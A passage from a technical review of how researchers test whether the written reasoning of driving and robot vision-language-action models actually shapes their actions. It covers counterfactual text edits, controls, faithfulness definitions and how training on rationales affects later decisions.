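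Changing the plan z could change both the move and the reason given for it. Editing the printed reason would not change the move, even if the reason has the same content as the plan, because the move depends on the plan and not on the text.

Okcu and colleagues cite work that decodes a model's future responses from its internal states, which is some evidence that such plans can exist. But a decodable plan may not influence the action, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. In their own experiments, Okcu and colleagues had an agent move through a grid with walls and separately asked it about its surroundings. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

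To show that a plan influences an action, a researcher has to change the hidden state before the model chooses and see whether the action changes. This is difficult to do precisely. Okcu and colleagues could read task information from hidden states, but editing those states gave them only limited control over the action. An edit broad enough to change the planned explanation might also change how the model represents the scene, and that could be why the action changes.

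## Deleting or replacing the text to see whether the action changes

If the text can affect the action, a tester can edit the text and rerun the rest of the computation. For the robot that writes "the exit sign points left, so turn left" before it moves, the tester can delete, scramble or reverse the sentence and see whether the move changes.

Edits differ in how precisely they show which part of the text mattered. Deleting the sentence removes the reason, the conclusion and several tokens' worth of computation at once. Changing only "points left" to "points right" tests the reason alone. The table lists the edits from least to most specific.

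| Edit | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | The presence of text matters, for whatever reason | The model may get the same action from the image, and might still follow a different text |
| Blank it with padding of equal length | The words matter, or the padding disrupts the model | As for deletion |
| Truncate it after each sentence | The missing part matters | The model had enough to go on already, from the text so far or from the input |
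| Paraphrase it | The wording matters as well as the meaning | The meaning may matter, or nothing in the text may |
| Swap in text from another case | The content matters, but it's unclear which part | The two texts may call for the same action |
| Invert the conclusion | The model follows the stated conclusion | The model may rely on the reasons or on the image |
| Alter only the reasons | The model uses the reasons | The model may copy the stated conclusion or rely on the image |

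Several of these tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and edited its reasoning before it answered. They truncated the reasoning to see whether the model had reached its answer early, replaced it with dots to see whether the extra computation alone helped, and paraphrased it to see whether the model was encoding information in its wording. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the reasoning.

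The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. In the truncation test, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves on another.

The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor guide to how much the reasoning influenced answers. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet truncating it changed more answers than on any other set except algebra. This can happen because reasoning can correct some answers while making about as many others wrong.

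If researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning and let the model write the rest, it can notice and correct the error. An unchanged answer may then mean that the model corrected the mistake, not that it ignored the text. Keeping the rest of the text fixed avoids this problem, but that text may still state the original conclusion.

### Controls

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to driving models, with unusually careful controls. They compared each edited run with an unedited run that used the same scene and random seed, so that an action expert would start from the same noise in both. They repeated the comparison with three seeds. To check the injection procedure itself, they also used it to reinsert the model's own unedited text.

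Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of edit = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrase path, original path),

where D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. A distance is never negative, so meaningless jitter would otherwise look like an effect. To put the results on a scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

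Another useful control is to replace the text with irrelevant text of equal length, such as part of a recipe. If the recipe disrupts the robot as much as reversing a direction in the text does, the disruption probably comes from unfamiliar input and not from the meaning of the words. A positive control, an edit that should change the action if the software works, is also useful. Without one, a tester cannot distinguish a model that ignores the text from software that failed to deliver the edited text. A confidence interval shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

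### Replaced reasoning in the Li Auto model

Lin and colleagues ran two replacement tests on their think-then-act model. In the first, already described, they inserted the same passage in every case. In the second, they let the model write its own reasoning, reversed the direction words in it, and had the model choose again. They also ran both tests on a second task, in which the model plots five waypoints towards a target such as a parked car.

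| Reasoning the model received | Navigation F1 | Average path error | Error at the last waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 3.17 m |
| Fixed passage | 11.84% | 2.00 m | 3.48 m |
| Its own, with directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m | 3.27 m |

The navigation decisions clearly depend on the text. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than merely matching words. But the fixed navigation passage ends by stating the decision, "turn right". In the training example they print, the reasoning also ends with the decision, which the answer then repeats. A model trained on such data can do well by copying the last direction it wrote, without using anything before it.

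They intended the second test to rule out copying, but it points the other way. In their example, the edited text still cites a left-turn elevator sign as the reason and then concludes "turn right". The reason and the conclusion now disagree, and the score fell almost as far as it did with the fixed passage. For a robot at an exit sign, the possibilities are these:

| Reason in the text | Conclusion in the text | Move if the model copies the conclusion | Move if the model uses the reason |
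|---|---|---|---|
| Sign points left | Turn left | Left | Left |
| Sign points left | Turn right | Right | Left |
| Sign points right | Turn left | Left | Right |

The second row corresponds to the reversed texts. The low F1 is consistent with the model copying the conclusion, and would be surprising if the model gave much weight to the sign. Lin and colleagues don't report a test like the one in the third row, which changes only the reason.

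Another way to separate the two is to remove the stated decision and then alter the sign. Lin and colleagues also trained a model that would suit this test, using shorter, "improved" reasoning. The sample they print of that reasoning ends with the sign and the permitted turns and doesn't state a decision. The model reached an F1 of 73.85%, but they don't report replacing its text.

F1 is also an indirect measure of copying, because it compares the output with the correct decision. If the model followed the fixed passage every time, its score would mainly reflect how often a right turn was correct. Counting how often the model turned right would have measured copying more directly. The paper also mentions controls with random and irrelevant text but gives no results for them. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, though, since both replacement texts came from the model's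 own writing.

The path errors changed much less. A phrase like "steer right-forward" gives a rough direction, but the waypoints need distances in metres, which the model has to take from the image. In many cases the reasoning also contained few direction words to reverse. And the error measures distance from the correct path, which can hide a change. A path that moves from a metre too far left to a metre too far right has the same error. Measuring the distance from the model's own original path, as Manalu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

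### A score for the contribution of reasoning

Lin and colleagues also measured dependence by blanking the text. Write v for the image, p for the prompt, r for the model's reasoning and d for the correct decision. Their reasoning score is

c_r = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃),

where r̃ is padding with as many tokens as r. Keeping the length the same preserves the positions of the later tokens, so the score concerns the content of the text and not its presence. They average it over the test cases.

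Think-then-act scored 1.81 on the navigation task. The score is a difference between logarithms, so it can be converted to a ratio of probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual kind in machine-learning software, the correct decision was typically about six times (e^1.81) as probable with the model's own reasoning as with padding. This ratio is a geometric mean because the score averages logarithms. On the path task, the score was 0.09, a ratio of only about 1.09.

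Some of the sixfold difference may have arisen because the padding itself disrupted the model, which would rarely have been trained on padding in that position. The score also tracks only the correct decision, so if the text made that decision more likely in half the cases and less likely in the other half, the average could be close to zero even though the text affected every decision.

The tables list c_r as 0.00 for decide-then-explain, but the paper's introduction says the score should be "N/A" when the pathway doesn't exist. "N/A" is the better choice because the formula needs the probability of a decision given earlier reasoning, and in this order no reasoning comes before the decision. Under the causal mask, replacing the later text could not change the probability, so the score would be zero however the model behaved. In a think-then-act model, a zero would suggest that the model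 did not use reasoning it could have used.

The same caution applies to their attention figures. When the decision came first, the share of its attention that went to previously generated tokens fell from 47.46% to 22.59%. Some of that fall is automatic, because far fewer tokens have been generated by then.

### What happened when the order changed

Deleting the text at run time and training a model to put it last are different experiments. Lin and colleagues ran the second, with these results on navigation:

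| Training | Order at run time | Navigation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Decision only | 73.49% |
| Think-then-act | Reasoning first | 72.14% |
| Decide-then-explain | Decision first | 74.50% |
| Half of each | Reasoning first | 71.71% |
| Half of each | Decision first | 74.04% |

The decide-then-explain model did best, even against the model without reasoning. Because its text was generated after the action, it can't have helped at run time, so any benefit must come from training. On the path task, the three separately trained models had nearly equal average errors of 1.82, 1.83 and 1.80 metres.

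The first three rows compare models with different weights. To separate the effect of training from that of order, the paper describes a planned test in which a think-then-act model runs in the reverse order without retraining, but the September 2026 version contains no result for it. The last two rows come closest to this test because they use a single set of weights. That model scored 2.33 points higher when it gave the decision first, so the order at run time seems to matter. But it was trained on both orders, and a model trained only to reason first might perform badly when it has to answer first.

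Lin and colleagues also tested two general-purpose video models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1, changing only whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first. Giving the answer first raised accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 points on three sets of questions about videos. Each model's weights were the same for both orders, but the models were answering questions, not controlling anything.

Whether reasoning before deciding helped depended on the model's earlier training. Reasoning first raised F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% in a model with only basic training in connecting images to language, but lowered it from 70.40% to 69.13% in one with general driving knowledge. The decision takes three tokens and the reasoning about 130, so a model that decides first and stops before explaining can deliver its decision about 44 times sooner.

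A repeat of the comparison used OpenVLA, an open robot model, on 90 simulated household tasks. The model succeeded in 62.0% of trials without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first. Each rate comes from 900 trials, ten per task, and has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone, so the 2.1-point gap between the two orders could easily be noise. The 62.0% baseline is attributed to an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gap between it and the other two rates.

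### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, came to nearly the opposite view of explicit reasoning in cars. They mainly tested whether 13 models could identify what affects a car's behaviour, using 7,285 questions, and whether the models' planned paths adapted to imagined changes in the scene. Models that answered well did not tend to plan more accurate paths. Comparing models this way can't show whether a given model's text influences its path, but an appendix describes a more direct test.

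The researchers used one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five incompatible texts in turn: be cautious because a pedestrian is approaching, brake at once because the light is red, speed up, turn left, and turn right. They repeated this with the camera images hidden, the car's recent motion hidden, and both hidden. If a model used the text, its five paths should have diverged.

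| Hidden from the model | Effect of the text on OpenREAD | Effect of the text on Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| Recent motion | None | None |
| Camera images | Some | None |
| Images and recent motion | Clear | None |

Two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, also showed no effect when they had the images, and produced meaningless paths without them. When the researchers removed only the reasoning, Alpamayo's path did not noticeably change, while OpenREAD's changed somewhat. The researchers judged all of these results from plotted curves, and reported no distances or results from multiple seeds.

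Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving models produce reasoning "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the trajectory. This describes only the effect measured in one scene. It is wrong about Alpamayo's architecture, in which the action expert reads the reasoning from the cache. The phrase would suit OneVL, a model discussed in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), because OneVL computes its actions from internal tokens generated before the text.

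Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded driving events and did find that changing the written decision shifted the path. The table shows how many metres the path shifted on average, beyond the shift caused by a paraphrase. For "mistake", another language model rewrote the decision; for "negate", a template reversed it; and for "swap", a decision from another scene replaced it.

| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
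|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |

For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did, but changing its meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deletion alone would have made the text look irrelevant. Deletion probably has little effect because the text normally repeats what the expert can already get from the images, whereas a false text adds conflicting information.

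AutoVLA, which writes its actions as tokens after its reasoning, shows the reverse pattern. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler affected the action more than any change to what the text said. For this model, a deletion test alone would overstate how closely the action follows the text's meaning.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* independently supports the deletion result for Alpamayo 1.5. Masking the reasoning from the part of the model that produces the trajectory slightly improved planning for Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. Removing the reasoning made OneVL slightly worse, even though OneVL's text is not connected to its actions. That difference must come from noise or from a side effect of cutting the generation short, so changes this small are weak evidence about whether the reasoning affects the action.

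Several things could explain why Chembu and colleagues saw no change. They used a scene from nuScenes, a dataset in a different format from the one Alpamayo normally receives, while Manalu and colleagues used its native format. An average shift of about 0.6 metres would also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The result in the bottom right-hand cell of the earlier table is odder, because the images and the motion were both hidden. The text was then almost the only information left about the scene, yet five contradictory texts still made no visible difference. The replacement text may never have reached the action expert, and a positive control would have shown whether it did.

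The evidence from 349 events should therefore count for more than the null result from one event. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning can influence its path, but the influence is modest compared with that of the cameras. But Manalu and colleagues' edits don't settle whether the model uses its reasons, because all three content edits change the stated decision. Some also change the reason, for example from "nudge left" around a truck on the right to "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

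### Text that changes the action in the wrong direction

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether correcting a model's reasoning also corrects its behaviour. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was about to turn left on a yellow arrow. When they substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed. The error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

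They then built a separate model that estimates whether unfinished reasoning is going wrong and, if it is, steers the next words without altering the driving model. Over 888 simulated drives, the average maximum distance from the recorded path fell from 28.04 to 26.38 metres. The improvement was larger on the 300 hardest drives, but the researchers had selected those because the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres. Some of them would probably have gone better on a second attempt even without steering, so the figure for all 888 drives is more reliable.

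Their results for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, were very different. They ran the same 100 episodes with several kinds of replacement text. One edit reversed only the claims about whether the gripper was holding something, and another reversed only the claims about where things were, so these two edits come close to changing the reasons alone.

| Reasoning the model received | Task success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
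|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The text had some effect, since the gripper commands changed in every edited condition. But text telling the robot to release an object instead of grasping it had less effect than gibberish did, and the edits did not detectably change the arm's distance from its target. The model seems to react more to a disturbance in the text than to the text's meaning. Some commands may also have changed indirectly, because once the arm moves differently, the camera images differ too.

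All the confidence intervals for the difference in task success include zero, but with 100 episodes, a true difference of up to about ten points is still possible. Karnik and colleagues also describe an earlier test of the same model, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which found it sensitive to the names of objects but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. In their own trial, reversing claims about an object's identity left success at 87%, so that sensitivity may depend on the task or on how testers edit the text.

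### Agreement between text and action is not a substitute

Replacement tests need access to the running model, but checking whether the text matches the action is not a reliable substitute. Manalu and colleagues measured both and found that a model could do well on one and poorly on the other. When AutoVLA announced a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases, yet its path responded more to missing text than to changed content. On the same driving events, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the announced side in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance, although it was the model that responded most consistently to content.

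The Alpamayo figure probably understates the agreement, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up on the right. This also shows how much an agreement check depends on the tester's definition of a match.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal account of why agreement is not enough. They divide a driving model's reasoning into steps z₁ to z_K. In their own model these are a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". Their definition of faithfulness, which they call mechanistic, requires that if a tester forces step k to take a new value z′, the action a follows

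p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of p(a | z_K) over the later steps that z′ leads to.

Here o is the observation, and "do" means that the tester sets the step by hand instead of letting the model write it. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so once the tester has replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows.

This condition is much stricter than being causally upstream. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning is upstream of its path but doesn't meet the condition, because the action expert also reads the images directly. Most robots would fail for the same reason.

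Foutter and colleagues then consider what a tester can check without intervening. They call a trace consistent if five pairs of items agree: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the path and the manoeuvre, and the path and the justification. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model must produce consistent traces. In such a model, each item gets its information only from the items before it in the chain, so every later item must be traceable to the earlier ones, and a perfect judge would find all five pairs consistent.

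Passing all five checks does not show that the reasoning determined the path, because a model could compute the path straight from the image and then write reasoning that fits it.

Even the first half of the proof assumes that each step follows from the last in the ordinary meaning of the words. A car might turn left whenever its text reads "right", and vice versa. Its action could depend entirely on the text, as the formula requires, and still fail the consistency check. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that the text is misleading, but weaker evidence that the text had no influence.

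Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The later version often had the better path even when its explanation was no better, or was worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning. But the two versions have different weights, so the comparison can't show whether either version's path depended on its explanation.

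The researchers then trained a planner with a reward for consistency. On recorded drives in Germany, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to reduce path error. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new planner both recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. In these trials, the researchers changed the scene and let each model write new reasoning, so a correct response could have come directly from the altered image instead of from the reasoning.

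## Separating what reasoning text does in training from what it does at run time

A model keeps whatever it learned from training on rationales, even if an engineer deletes the rationales it writes at run time. This helps explain why models trained to explain their actions afterwards sometimes act better than models never trained to explain, even though the explanation comes too late to affect the action. The Li Auto parking model made its best decisions after this kind of training, and EvolveNav's success rate rose when its training included rationales that almost certainly can't affect its moves at run time.

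### How training on explanations changes later decisions

For each training example, the model receives an input x, the correct decision d and a prepared explanation r. In the decide-then-explain order, training tries to raise

log p(d | x) + log p(r | d, x).

The software does this by changing the model's weights θ by a small step of size η:

new θ = θ + η · [∇ log p(d | x) + ∇ log p(r | d, x)].

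The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. The same weights produce both the decision and the explanation, so the explanation's gradient also changes the weights behind the next decision. For a new input x* with correct decision d*, the explanation term changes log p(d* | x*) by approximately

η · ⟨∇ log p(d* | x*), ∇ log p(r | d, x)⟩,

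where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the explanation improves the new decision, and if it is negative, the training makes the decision worse. The sum is zero when the decision and the explanation share no weights, as in the car that Kim and colleagues built with a frozen controller.

Training a model on explanations can change how it chooses actions, even when each explanation comes after the action. The causal mask stops earlier tokens from using information from later ones, but gradients still flow from later tokens back to earlier ones during training. To predict the word "sign" in an explanation, the model attends to the keys and values at the image positions. If it predicts the word badly, training adjusts the weights that computed those keys and values, and the model uses the same weights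 to make its next decision.

Suppose a single weight w sets how strongly a robot responds to an exit sign. The robot gives both the correct left turn and the words "the exit sign points left" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, both probabilities are 50%, and the gradient of each log probability is 0.5. With a step size of 1, training on the turn alone raises w to 0.5 and the probability of the turn to 62%. Training on both the turn and the explanation raises w to 1 and the probability of the turn to 73%. If an engineer then deletes every explanation the robot writes at run time, the probability of the turn stays at 73%.

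An explanation that only restates the decision would teach the robot much less, because the robot could predict the explanation from the decision "left" without using the image.

The gain in this example comes from training on explanations of other scenes, which another model may have written. A higher success rate after such training is therefore not evidence that a particular explanation influenced the action it accompanies.

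### Aux-Think

The most direct comparison in navigation comes from *Aux-Think*, by researchers at Renmin University of China, Horizon Robotics and a Beijing research institute. Their agent receives written directions, the current camera image and eight earlier ones. It outputs a text command to move forward 25, 50 or 75 centimetres, turn 15, 30 or 45 degrees, or stop.

The researchers trained four versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same set of more than 320,000 navigation steps. A larger model had written the reasoning for each step after receiving the correct action, so the reasoning justified that action.

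| Training | Output at run time | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Action | 35.1% | 1.25 s |
| Reasoning, then action | Reasoning, then action | 11.4% | 30.62 s |
| Action, then reasoning | Action, then reasoning | 29.0% | 28.97 s |
| Reasoning as a separate task | Action | 41.3% | 1.25 s |

In the last version, some training examples ask for the action and others ask for step-by-step reasoning about the same kind of input. The two outputs never appear in one sequence, and at run time the software uses only the action prompt. The 6.2-point gain over the model without reasoning must therefore come through the weights. (The complete Aux-Think method reaches 46.0% with two further training tasks.)

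The gain may not be specific to reasoning. When the researchers left out the reasoning task and trained the agent to predict its next three actions instead of one, success rose from 35.1% to 41.4%, so this training helped just as much as the reasoning task did.

Most of the rationales are 200 to 300 words long, while an action takes only a few, so the reasoning could dominate the training of the two combined formats. To reduce its weight, the researchers multiplied its part of the loss by 0.1, which raised the reasoning-first model to 15.9% and the action-first model to 30.8%. Multiplying it by 0.01 gave 12.2% and 29.3%. Both models still scored lower than the one without reasoning.

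### Why the later explanation can't disturb the action

The action-first model scored about six points below the one without reasoning. *Aux-Think* suggests that having to explain the action afterwards "alters the model's hidden states", perhaps by reserving capacity or shifting attention, and that this can make the action worse.

The later tokens cannot do this, because the action is already in the output when the model starts the explanation. Earlier explanations can't affect the next action through the history either, because the history consists of images. If generation stopped right after each action, this model should make the same moves and still succeed in 29.0% of runs, in a small fraction of the time.

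One of two other possible explanations is that training changed the weights. The model may have learned to prepare its explanation while choosing the action, which made the choice worse. The suggestion about reserved capacity makes sense in this form, but the choice would still be worse even if the software never let the model write the explanation.

The other is a changed prompt. If the action-first model's prompt also requested reasoning, the request could have influenced the action, as the worked examples influenced the label in Ye and Durrett's label-first tests.

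The reweighting results cast some doubt on whether training on explanations caused the whole drop in success. At a weight of 0.01, a 300-word rationale counts about as much as three words. If the explanation's gradient were the only cause, success should have returned to nearly 35.1%, but it stayed at 29.3%. The markers that the combined formats put around the reasoning and the action may also have had an effect. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap as well, since the paper gives only one success rate per version.

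The reasoning-first model differs because its text comes before the action. The researchers point out that it learned to reason only about ideal routes, so once it strays from the route, its reasoning may go wrong and lead to further wrong moves. This is plausible, but training might also have damaged the model's ability to choose actions, and a score of 11.4% is consistent with both explanations.

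### Training on reasoning without letting the action read it

TacitVLA, which NVIDIA published in October 2026, separates them more cleanly. Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a model with a language backbone and an action expert. The No Reasoning version learns only to act. In the Explicit Reasoning version, the backbone also learns to write reasoning, and the expert attends to that text. TacitVLA trains on the same sequences as Explicit Reasoning, but a mask always hides the reasoning from the expert. The loss for both reasoning versions is

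L = L_movement + λ · L_text,

where the first term penalises errors in the expert's movement and the second penalises errors in the backbone's text, including a copy of the movement written as tokens. No Reasoning keeps that copy and omits the reasoning. The difference between TacitVLA and No Reasoning therefore measures the effect of training on reasoning, and the difference between Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA measures the effect of letting the expert read it.

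The deployed TacitVLA writes no reasoning in driving or on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A developer who wants an explanation can generate one after the action, as Lu and colleagues did for their illustrations, without changing the action. In tests that require memory, the model writes down its current subtask while the robot is already moving, and the software adds this note to a ledger that the model reads before later actions.

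| Test | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (LIBERO with altered conditions), success | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| RoboMME counting tasks (memory), success | 79.0% | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| RMBench (memory), success | 60.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |

TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning's overall scores and responded in 147 milliseconds instead of 495 on LIBERO and 127 instead of 269 in driving. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough. They point out that Explicit Reasoning generates its text from the same images and instructions that the expert already receives, so the text gives the expert extra computation but no new information.

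The two memory tests are weaker evidence about training, because No Reasoning lacks the ledger as well as the reasoning. Nearly all of TacitVLA's 17.1-point lead on RMBench comes from one task, in which the robot must press buttons a set number of times. TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% of those runs and No Reasoning in 7.7%, while on the other three tasks they were within about a point of each other. On the button task, the text served as a record of earlier presses, so it affected later actions at run time. The gains of 5.3 points on LIBERO-Plus and 6.1 points in driving are better evidence of a training effect. Even in those tests, TacitVLA keeps a prompt that requests reasoning, so the comparison includes any effect of that prompt.

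Methods with similar average scores can also perform differently under particular conditions. When Lu and colleagues moved the camera in LIBERO-Plus, Explicit Reasoning succeeded in 51.5% of cases, TacitVLA in 42.2% and No Reasoning in 41.0%. With added sensor noise, TacitVLA succeeded in 60.0%, Explicit Reasoning in 51.1% and No Reasoning in 51.7%. Each condition had about 1,600 cases, too many for random variation in the test runs to explain gaps of nine points, although random variation in training might. In driving, TacitVLA and No Reasoning both averaged 0.87 kilometres per infraction, and Explicit Reasoning averaged 1.01. Reading the text may therefore help in some situations and hurt in others.

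### Reasoning dropout

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from embodied chain-of-thought, which places text tokens before action tokens. It compares several methods, called ECoT-Lite, for using the same reasoning data.

In reasoning dropout, the software removes a random number of reasoning steps from each training example, sometimes all of them. The model therefore learns to act both with and without reasoning. At run time, the software can skip the reasoning by starting the model's output with "ACTION:".

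The table shows success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, averaged over three difficulty levels, and on Bridge, a setup with a real robot arm.

| Training | Reasoning written at run time? | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning as a separate task | No | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Reasoning supplied as input, but not learned | No | 70.3% | Not tested |
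| Reasoning in an earlier training stage | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

On LIBERO-90, the dropout model did as well without writing its reasoning as the full model did with it. Its training to predict the reasoning helps explain why. The model in the third row was trained like the dropout model, with reasoning randomly removed from its input, but without a loss term for predicting the reasoning. Adding that term raised success by 6.1 points, the kind of effect the gradient argument predicts. Another version, with meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning, scored only 63% to 64%, so extra computation alone didn't help.

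The Bridge results separate the two effects within a single trained model. Many of the Bridge training examples had no reasoning, so an existing embodied chain-of-thought model had already learned to act without it. Chen and colleagues ran that model without its reasoning and reported the result as dropout. Training with reasoning therefore accounts for the rise from 50.5% to 60.4%, and writing the reasoning at run time accounts for the further rise to 77.5%.

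Each version had about 111 real-robot trials. The 9.9-point training effect is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The 17.1-point run-time effect is nearly three times its standard error. Some of it may reflect less practice at acting without reasoning, but the failures are consistent with the text having helped. Without the text, which would have given object positions and movements, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

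Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a model to memorise the reasoning, while the more varied Bridge tasks require it to work things out each time. If so, a robot that can do without its reasoning on familiar tasks may still need it on new ones. The best way to train on reasoning also varies, since training on it as a separate task added 6.2 points in Aux-Think but only 1.9 in Chen and colleagues' study.

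### Evidence from code and question answering

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, found a similar pattern in programming. Models trained to write code first and explain it afterwards did 9.86% better than models trained to reason first, a relative gain that would raise a score of 50% to about 55%. But the order changed both in training and at run time, so the result could mean that explanations are good training material, that reasoning first leads the model into errors, or both.

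An older argument for putting the prediction first, which doesn't depend on shared weights, is that the predictor can train on examples without explanations. In *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) considered a dataset in which n examples have a label and an explanation and m more have only a label. A predict-then-explain system can train its predictor on all n + m examples, because the prediction p(d | x) doesn't involve the explanation. An explain-then-predict system needs explanations to train both of its parts, so it can use only the n examples that have them.

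They tested this on the e-SNLI sentence pairs. With explanations for 10% of the examples, predict-then-explain reached 90.81% accuracy and explain-then-predict 83.87%.

This result doesn't show that explanations improve decisions. Jang and Lukasiewicz used separate networks for predicting and explaining, and the predictor scored 90.81% whether they had explanations for 10%, 30% or all of the examples. They also trained one network to produce both the label and the explanation. With all the explanations, this joint model scored 90.91%, so sharing weights with the explanation task barely improved the score. On a set of commonsense questions, the joint model did worse than the separate predictor.

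If training on explanations does help, the next thing to establish is whether the reasoning in them matters. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by shuffling the words. They trained three small language models on rationales that a larger model had written for three sets of commonsense questions. The averages over all nine combinations are:

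| Training and output format | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then label | 69.9% |
| Label, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 32.7% |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |

When the rationale came after the label, shuffled text kept about 86% of the gain. These models can't have learned to follow the rationale's argument, because shuffling had destroyed it. The choice of words still mattered. A few key words from each rationale worked as well as the whole text when Wadhwa and colleagues chose them by their measured influence on a model's answer, but words chosen with Word2Vec, an older measure of word similarity, gave almost no gain. When shuffled text came before the label, accuracy collapsed, because the models had to choose an answer after writing gibberish.

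### A design that separates the two effects

Most of these studies change the training and the run-time order together. To separate the effects, a study would need to run each trained model in both orders, with the reasoning before the action and after it. It would also need to include a model that never trained on reasoning and one that trained on shuffled explanations.

The grid below shows the Aux-Think success rates, with the best reweighted results in brackets. "Action first" includes runs with no reasoning, since text generated after the action can't change it. Letters mark combinations the researchers didn't report.

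| Training | Action first at run time | Reasoning first at run time |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.1% | A |
| Reasoning, then action | B | 11.4% (15.9%) |
| Action, then reasoning | 29.0% (30.8%) | C |
| Reasoning as a separate task | 41.3% | D |
| Action, then shuffled reasoning | E | F |

| Empty cell | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| A | Whether written reasoning changes the moves of a model that never trained on it |
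| B | Whether the 11.4% comes from the text written at run time or from the training |
| C | Whether a model that learned to explain afterwards would act better or worse if it reasoned first |
| D | Whether the most successful model gains or loses by writing its reasoning before it acts |
| E | Whether the action-first model's low score depends on coherent reasoning in its training data |
| F | How much damage text does before an action when it contains no argument at all |

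Cell D would be the easiest to fill, because the model can already write reasoning when prompted. The researchers would only have to put that text before the action. Any difference from 41.3% would then come from the run-time input, because the weights would be the same.

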